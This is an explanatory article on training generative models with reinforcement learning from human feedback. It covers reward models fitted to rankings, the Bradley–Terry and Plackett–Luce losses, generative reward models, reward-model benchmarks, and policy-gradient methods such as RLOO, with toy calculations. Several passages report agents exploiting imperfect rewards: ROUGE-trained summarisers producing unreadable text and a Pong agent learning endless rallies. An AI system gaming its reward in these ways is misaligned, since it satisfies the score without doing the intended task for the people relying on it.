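# Training generative models against a reward learned from human rankings

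## What does it mean to train a generator against a learned reward?

A generative model produces new text, images, sound or other data. One way to improve it is to use people's judgements of its outputs. The model generates several outputs for the same request, people rank them, and engineers train a second model to predict the rankings by giving each output a numerical score. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score higher. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT, as Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers have also applied the same method to images, video, music, speech and molecules.

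The model being trained is the generator (reinforcement learning texts call it the policy), and the model that scores its outputs is the reward model. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Usually the reward comes from the task itself, like the points in a video game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model that predicts human opinion and may get it wrong.

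### How a generator produces an output

A text generator works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output is complete. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

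$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator and $T$ is the number of tokens. Because each draw is random, the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs, and people can rank these outputs.

Real generators have far too many possible outputs to list. A toy case keeps the arithmetic manageable: one prompt and only three possible outputs.

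| Output | Starting probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

If C is three tokens long and the generator gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is the 0.1 in the table. This generator produces its worst output in 60% of draws and its best in 10%. Its expected reward, the average over many draws, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

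### What imitation leaves out

Developers first train a generator on examples, usually a large body of existing text. Training makes the next token of each example as probable as possible by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$. Suppose the examples for the toy prompt contain A six times in ten, B three times and C once. The loss is then lowest when the generator gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss depends only on how often each output occurs, so the best probability for C is 0.1 even if C is the best answer.

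Developers can and do choose better examples, but even excellent examples don't show which departures from them matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) notes that the objective also makes no allowance for the many other acceptable summaries of an article, which may differ in wording or sentence order.

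*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described a further weakness of training on example text, called exposure bias. During training the model always continues text from the data, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake puts it in a situation it never encountered in training, and errors accumulate. Training on the model's own samples avoids this. Judging complete samples also evaluates each response as a whole, and low rankings provide information about what to make less likely, which a collection of good examples cannot do.

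### Why people compare outputs

Somebody still has to say which outputs are good. Writing a formula to score them is hard for most things people care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. Asking people to score outputs out of ten is easier, but one person may give a seven to an output that another gives a five, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

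In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some participants typed a number for each item, and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted scores 46%; for areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Comparison was also faster in all seven tasks.

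The gap was much smaller in the two tasks that had no right answer, which are the closest to judging a generator's output. For these, the researchers counted disagreements between participants instead of errors, and found 29% against 31% for advertising taglines and 22% against 27% for the relevance of search results. A comparison also carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Comparisons are therefore better only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and Shah and colleagues advised checking whether they are on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

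Later experience with reward learning mostly favours comparisons over scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When they fitted reward models to simulated scores and comparisons, comparisons worked much better on robot control, but neither was consistently better on video games. Comparisons of text are noisy too. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four texts for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

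### The loop

Put together, the method runs as follows.

1. Developers take a generator pretrained on a large body of data and usually fine-tune it on examples of the kind of output they want. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model.
2. They sample several outputs for each of many prompts. For the toy prompt, a handful of draws might give A, A, B and C.
3. A judge, usually a person, puts the outputs for each prompt in order of preference. These are ranked samples, and any two of them make a comparison. Here the judge prefers C to B and B to A.
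4. The developers fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, so that outputs the judge preferred get higher numbers. In the toy case it returns 0, 1 and 2.
5. They train the generator to raise its expected reward. The generator produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards outputs that scored well.
6. They may then sample from the improved generator, collect new rankings, refit the reward model and carry on.

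The first step, pretraining, matters because a generator with random settings almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding when the vocabulary has ten thousand words or more and sentences are 10 to 30 words long. Ranzato and colleagues tried to start reinforcement learning from such a generator and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time. A pretrained generator already puts most of its probability on sensible text, so training can use the reward to favor some sensible sentences over others.

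In principle a person could score every output in step 5, but that would take too much human time, so a reward model does the scoring instead. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled outputs to train each generator. For their simplest tasks they used only 5,000 human judgements, so the reward model scored about 400 outputs for each human judgement. This approach depends on the reward model accurately scoring outputs that no person has seen.

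The learned reward becomes more likely to be wrong as the generator changes. The rankings in step 3 cover outputs the old generator tended to produce, and by the end of step 5 the new generator may produce quite different ones. Step 6 remedies this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training.

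Developers also need a measure of how far the generator has moved from the reference model. The usual one is KL divergence, the average, over the generator's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The toy generator's divergence is zero before training. If training changes its probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.59, and the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If training puts all the probability on C, the expected reward reaches its maximum of 2 and the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30.

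This version of reinforcement learning is rather simpler in structure than the kind used in games or robotics. In a game, each action changes the situation in which the player takes the next one, and rewards may arrive along the way. In the standard form of RLHF, Lambert explains, a prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, and the episode ends after one reward.

### Earlier rewards: formulas for text quality

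Researchers trained text generators with reinforcement learning before RLHF existed. In the mid-2010s, the reward was typically a formula that measured how much the output overlapped with a human-written reference. BLEU, a standard measure for translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, common for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output, and its ROUGE-2 version does this by counting word pairs.

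Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards in 2015, and scores rose by 1 to 3 points over training on examples alone. In summarisation, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2. But the summariser trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the model that had only imitated examples, so training to improve one measure of quality had worsened the other.

Raising an automatic score did not always improve human ratings. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning on BLEU raised the BLEU score but barely changed how people rated the translations. The researchers offered several possible explanations: they had tested only 500 examples, the gain in BLEU was small (0.81 points), and BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, published the following year, supports the last explanation.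 Training on ROUGE alone raised the ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, from 38.3 to 41.2, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10. One high-scoring summary included "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on examples raised readability to 7.0.

Overlap formulas are still used as rewards, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a faster way to compute BLEU during training for this purpose. For open-ended writing, though, the obvious next step was to get the reward from people. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) took a step towards this in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, training a translation system on artificial ratings that had the noise and skew of real ones.

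### From simulated robots to text

The modern training loop was developed on tasks other than text generation. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human feedback, but in small settings or with hand-designed features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues got the approach to work with deep neural networks. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The team trained a reward model on these choices while training the agent against it, and kept collecting new clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

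With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated control tasks without ever seeing the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score with the same family of algorithms. The results with real people are from a single run per task, so small differences mean little. More strikingly, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which anyone can recognise but nobody had a good formula for, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

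The same experiments showed why fresh samples matter. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) then combined comparisons with recordings of human play.

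Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to pretrained language models in 2019. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations, since someone who has read the prompt can judge four with little extra effort. They also subtracted a KL divergence penalty from the reward. On a stylistic task, people preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 such choices to the original model's 86% of the time. Offline and online data collection worked equally well on this task. On a harder task, summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with online collection to the one trained with offline collection 71% of the time.

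*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, introduced the recipe that became standard for chatbots: fine-tuning on examples, fitting a reward model, then running reinforcement learning against it. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading language models go through many rounds of training, which include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as a known answer or a unit test.

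## How are rankings of samples turned into a reward?

A ranking gives only an order, but training the generator requires a number for each output. Developers therefore assume that every output has a hidden reward and that a judge's choices are noisy evidence of it. They then look for the rewards that make the judges' actual choices most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption about how rewards produce choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Each output $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and its chance of beating output $j$ is its share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ allows the reward $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_i$ then leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

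$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two samples' rewards into the probability that the first beats the second. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. In the toy case, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so B beats A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, C beats B with the same probability, and C beats A with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

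Because the model gives each output a single number, it cannot represent circular preferences, where most judges prefer C to B, B to A and A to C. Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

### The loss and its gradient

Each comparison in the training data consists of a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives the judge's choice a probability of $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$. Developers want the parameters that make the whole set of choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so they add up logarithms instead, and they reverse the sign so that smaller is better. The loss for one comparison is then

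$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Write $\Delta$ for the difference inside the brackets. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

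Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ sets the size of the step. It is the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so surprising choices change the model most.

| Judge's choice | Reward difference Δ | Probability of that choice | Loss | Step size 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
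| C over A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over B | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| A over C | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

When judges disagree about a pair and a fraction $q$ of them prefer the first output, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, or $\Delta=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. A 73% majority therefore gives a difference of about 1. When the judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. This is one reason reward models overfit easily, and Lambert says that developers usually make only one pass over the data.

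If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and output, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

### From pairs to whole rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a ranking of any length. It treats the judge as choosing the best output from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice falls on an output with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If $y_1$ is the output ranked first and $y_K$ the one ranked last, then

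$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For the toy ranking C, B, A, the three strengths are $e^2\approx7.39$, $e^1\approx2.72$ and $e^0=1$. The judge picks C first with probability 7.39/11.11 ≈ 0.67, then B over A with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has probability of about 0.49. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge names only the best of several outputs, only the first factor is used.

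Developers can also split a ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each, which is a slightly different calculation from the Plackett–Luce loss. Treating the three toy comparisons as independent gives 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 0.47, and it leaves about 13% of the probability on circular results that no ranking can contain. Lambert gives the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples of models that used the Plackett–Luce loss, while InstructGPT used pairs.

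### What rankings leave undetermined

The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them. Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 fit the toy rankings as well as 0, 1 and 2. The constant can differ between prompts because judges only compare outputs for the same prompt. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another is therefore not evidence that the second output is better.

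*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets the reward's overall constant by shifting the reward model so that answers written by the human labellers score zero on average. This shift doesn't remove constants that vary between prompts, but training algorithms can remove them by comparing each output's reward with the reward the generator's outputs usually get on the same prompt.

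The comparisons do determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling the toy rewards would raise B's chance of beating A from 0.73 to 0.88. The scale reflects how consistently judges choose one output over another, which depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. Suppose 99% of judges prefer a text without a spelling mistake to one with it, while only 60% notice a false claim and reject it. The fitted differences in reward are ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A generator trained on these rewards would gain more than ten times as much reward from correcting the spelling mistake as from correcting the false claim.

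One remedy is to ask judges how strong their preference is. Lambert describes how Meta did this for its Llama 2 language model, using the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. If a judge rates two outputs 5 and 2, for example, the margin could be 3, and the reward model must separate them by more than 3 before it gives the judge's choice better than even odds. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as it scaled up, and most developers still reduce ratings to a winner and a loser.

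### A language model with one number as its output

Scoring the quality of an answer to a prompt requires much of what a language model has already learned, so developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model. Its last layer normally converts the hidden state, an internal list of numbers, into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

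The score usually comes from the hidden state at the final token, because a model that reads from left to right has processed the whole prompt and answer by then. Liu, Shi and Sun list this hidden state as 4,096 numbers long for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Training generally adjusts the entire network along with the new layer, so the features adapt to the judges' preferences.

The reward model can be smaller than the generator. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train generators with up to 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and using them for reinforcement learning took much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models produced equally strong generators. Results were also similar whether the reward model started from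 plain GPT-3 or from a version already fine-tuned on examples.

Some reward models learn from labels instead of comparisons. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer will be correct, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Both suit mathematics better than essays, because "correct" has no clear meaning for an essay.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

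OpenAI's labellers saw four to nine outputs for each prompt. They rated each output from 1 to 7, answered questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings but left out the ties, so the training data contained no direct evidence that two outputs deserved the same reward.

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. With 33,000 training prompts, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. Ranking therefore produces many comparisons with little labeling effort, but they are far from independent. If C beats B and B beats A, the ranking already implies that C beats A. Nine outputs have 9! possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons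 could carry.

This overlap caused trouble in training. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each output took part in up to $K-1$ comparisons, so the model effectively trained on it several times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the solution: keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses,

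$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The reward model processes each output once, and those scores serve all the comparisons. This saved computation and considerably improved accuracy on held-out data. As Lambert notes, the averaging also prevents prompts with nine outputs from dominating those with four.

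### Noisy judges and the amount of data

Judges often disagree about how to rank samples. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. To test how well reward models predict the rankings of people they were not trained on, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

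An accuracy of 72% is close to the rate at which one labeller agrees with another, which is 72.6%. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, that agreement rate would mean each labeller sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so a perfect predictor of the majority would match a given labeller's choice 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some comparisons and tossed a coin on the rest, no predictor could exceed about 73%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether InstructGPT's reward model was close to the highest achievable accuracy or well below it. Both estimates also treat all disagreement as chance, so they ignore cases where people want different things.

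Random errors shrink the differences between learned rewards. If judges answered at random on a fifth of the toy comparisons, C would beat A 80% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted difference would fall from 2 to about 1.4. With enough data, the learned rewards would still put the samples in the order C, B, A. Errors that consistently favor the same kind of sample are worse, because more data only reinforces them.

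The closer judges are to evenly split between two outputs, the more comparisons are needed to tell which is better. If 60% of judges prefer one output to another, 100 independent judgements of that pair give a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%, barely enough to say which is better. If a fifth of the answers were random, roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons would be needed.

Collecting 100 judgements for every pair would be far too expensive, but the reward model can pool evidence across prompts. If judges reject made-up facts in many different answers, the model can learn to penalise made-up facts in answers nobody has judged. Narrow tasks therefore need fewer comparisons. The simulated robots and the stylistic writing task needed far fewer than InstructGPT, which had to handle any request its customers might make.

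### Reward models that write a judgement first

A generative reward model uses a language model's ability to write, unlike a reward model that returns only a number. It reads the prompt and two outputs, often writes an analysis of them, and then names the better one. In the simplest version, known as LLM-as-a-judge, developers give an existing chatbot instructions on how to judge. They can also train a model to judge, using ordinary next-token training to make the label of the preferred output more probable. The order in which the outputs appear can affect the judgment, so developers need to vary it.

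*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two kinds of reward model to test whether better judging leads to better training. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 human preferences. The generative reward model was clearly better at picking the preferred output on two sets of test comparisons, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when each reward model was used to train a generator.

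Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. With a generative reward model, this usually comes from comparing each sample with a single reference answer and using the probability that the model assigns to the sample's label. However, once the model has written out its reasoning, that reasoning often already determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related test, where the generative model judged outputs one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Two good answers of different quality may then receive almost the same reward. The probability also reflects the model's confidence, which may not match how much better the answer is.

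Wang and colleagues fix this by using only the verdicts and counting wins. In one version, the judge compares the samples for a prompt with one another, and each sample gets a reward of 0.1 for every other sample it beats. On the toy outputs, with a judge that always chose correctly, C would get 0.2, B 0.1 and A 0. Verdicts can be circular, so the researchers can ask for each one several times, take a majority vote, and look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. In the other version, the judge compares each sample with a fixed set of anchor answers that the reference model generated beforehand.

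The table gives win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The model tested is an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator that reasons before answering. Its win rate was 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | 3-billion reward model | 8-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
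| Generative, probability as reward | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Same, without written reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Generative, tournament wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 37.5 | 41.3 |

With the smaller reward model, using the generative model's probability raised the score by less than one point over the ordinary reward model, while counting tournament wins raised it by almost six. The claim that probabilities bring little benefit has less support with the larger reward model, where using them raised the score by 2.6 points on this test but lowered it by 1.5 on another, WildBench.

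Extra computation explains only part of the improvement from counting wins. When given as many queries as the repair, the probability method reached 32.8% with majority voting, well below the repair's 36.4%. Training with the anchors took 10.6 hours, only slightly longer than the 10.5 for the probability method and less than the 13.2 for the tournament.

The generative reward model was trained on explanations written by the human judges, and the ordinary one wasn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a judgement. This difference may help explain why Lambert reports the opposite ranking, in which generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones on reward-model tests. The win rates are also weaker evidence because they come from AI judges, not people. The gains on MATH-500 are stronger evidence because its mathematics problems have known answers. With the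 larger reward model, the tournament raised scores from 41.2% to 46.4%, and anchors raised them to 47.8%.

Counting wins also shows only roughly how far apart samples are in quality. If C were barely better than B and both were far better than A, a tournament with a reliable judge would still space the three evenly. More anchors of varied quality give a finer scale, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the benefit levelled off or reversed slightly by 256 anchors, perhaps because many were too similar.

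### Testing a reward model

The standard test of a reward model measures how often it gives the preferred output the higher score on comparisons held back from training. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public benchmark, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Other benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content without being affected by style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios.

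*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with newly collected human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as having 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Outside the ties, a reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. This format alone lowers scores. A model that ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

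A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is an imperfect guide to the results of training against it. Suppose the correct order of three outputs, from best to worst, is C, B, A. A reward model that orders them C, A, B and another that orders them B, C, A each get two of the three comparisons right, but unrestrained training against the first leads to C, the best output, and against the second to B. A reward model can therefore produce a good generator without being perfectly accurate, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes. Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences in reward, which affects how strongly training favours one output over another.

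The direct way to test a reward model is to train a generator against it and ask people to judge the results, but doing this for every candidate is too expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which cheaper measures predict the outcome. They calculated 12 measures across 12 domains, using human preferences and questions with checkable answers, then ran full RLHF and had people on a crowdsourced platform compare the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. Frick and colleagues released their tests as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

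Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores, by contrast, correlate highly with performance in later use. They acknowledge that better evaluation of reward models has not improved the models trained with them to the same degree, and that simpler methods without a separate reward model reportedly work better in many cases.

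## How is the generator trained to score higher?

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. A program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. This calculation fails between a text generator and its reward model because the generator computes probabilities, but the reward model reads a token that a program has drawn at random using those probabilities. If a change in the parameters moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, the program will nearly always draw the same token as before, and the reward won't change. Occasionally it will draw a different token, and the reward will jump. The derivative of the reward is therefore zero or undefined, so it can't be used for training.

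### The policy gradient

The average reward over many draws does change smoothly with the probabilities. For one prompt it is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The reward of each output is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on the generator's parameters $\theta$. The sum still has far too many terms to compute. The way round this is an identity from the chain rule, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient back into an average over the generator's own outputs:

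$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, a program samples some outputs, computes the change in the parameters that would make each one more likely, and weights that change by the output's reward. The calculation doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so the reward could also come from a person, a unit test or a BLEU score.

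In the toy case, suppose the generator holds one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the three outputs, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities (each probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the logit). The gradient for output $i$ then works out as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

| Output | Probability | Reward minus expected reward | Gradient on the logit |
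|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | +1.5 | +0.15 |

C's reward exceeds the average by three times as much as B's, but the generator produces C a third as often, so their gradients are equal. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.49, 0.38 and 0.13 and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.64. Later in training, once the expected reward passes 1, B falls below average and its gradient turns negative. Policy gradient training therefore tends to improve a generator through the decent outputs it already produces, and the probability of an excellent output that it almost never produces rises slowly at first.

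### Baselines and advantages

The gradients in the table are averages over infinitely many draws, and a single draw gives a much rougher estimate. The toy generator produces A in 60% of draws, and because A has a reward of 0, the logits don't change. In 10% of draws it produces C, and the update is large. The variance of the single-draw estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.63, while the squared length of the gradient itself is only 0.135.

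The arbitrary constant in the rewards can make this much worse. With rewards of 100, 101 and 102, every draw, including A, would get a huge push upwards. The average gradient would be unchanged because the pushes cancel in the long run, but the variance of the gradient from a single draw would be about 5,500.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This doesn't alter the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so

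$$\mathbb E\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The natural baseline is the reward the generator usually gets on that prompt. Subtracting it from an output's reward gives the advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than expected. With a baseline of 0.5, the variance in the toy example falls from 0.63 to 0.25. It stays at 0.25 for rewards of 100, 101 and 102 if the baseline rises by the same amount. Drawing A now also updates the generator, since A's advantage is −0.5.

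Common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline and how much they let one batch of samples change the generator. Most also penalize the generator for diverging from the reference model, either by lowering the reward or by adding a term to the loss.

### RLOO: the other samples as a baseline

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, often uses a running average of all past rewards as its baseline. That is cheap, but prompts differ in difficulty and in the arbitrary constant of their rewards, and one average can't suit them all. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. For $k$ samples, the advantage of sample $i$ is

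$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Suppose the toy generator draws A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Each sample's baseline is the average reward of the other three, which is 1 for each A, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C. Subtracting the baselines from the rewards gives advantages of −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67. The program multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that sample's log-probability, averages the four results, updates the generator and draws new samples. Leaving a sample's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

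The generator can learn only about outputs it samples. In 66% of groups of four, C never appears. In 13% of groups, all four samples are A, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

An RLOO run must keep the generator, the reference model and the reward model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and the generator needs several times more because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, also trains another network for its baseline. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the lower memory use of REINFORCE methods to the absence of this network.

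### One score for many tokens

RLOO treats a whole output as a single action, so every token in it gets the same advantage. Suppose a generator answers a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, where only the 10 is wrong. If the answer scores below average, RLOO makes all of its tokens less likely, including the nine correct numbers. The correct numbers also occur in answers that score well, so this evens out, but only over many samples. Working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

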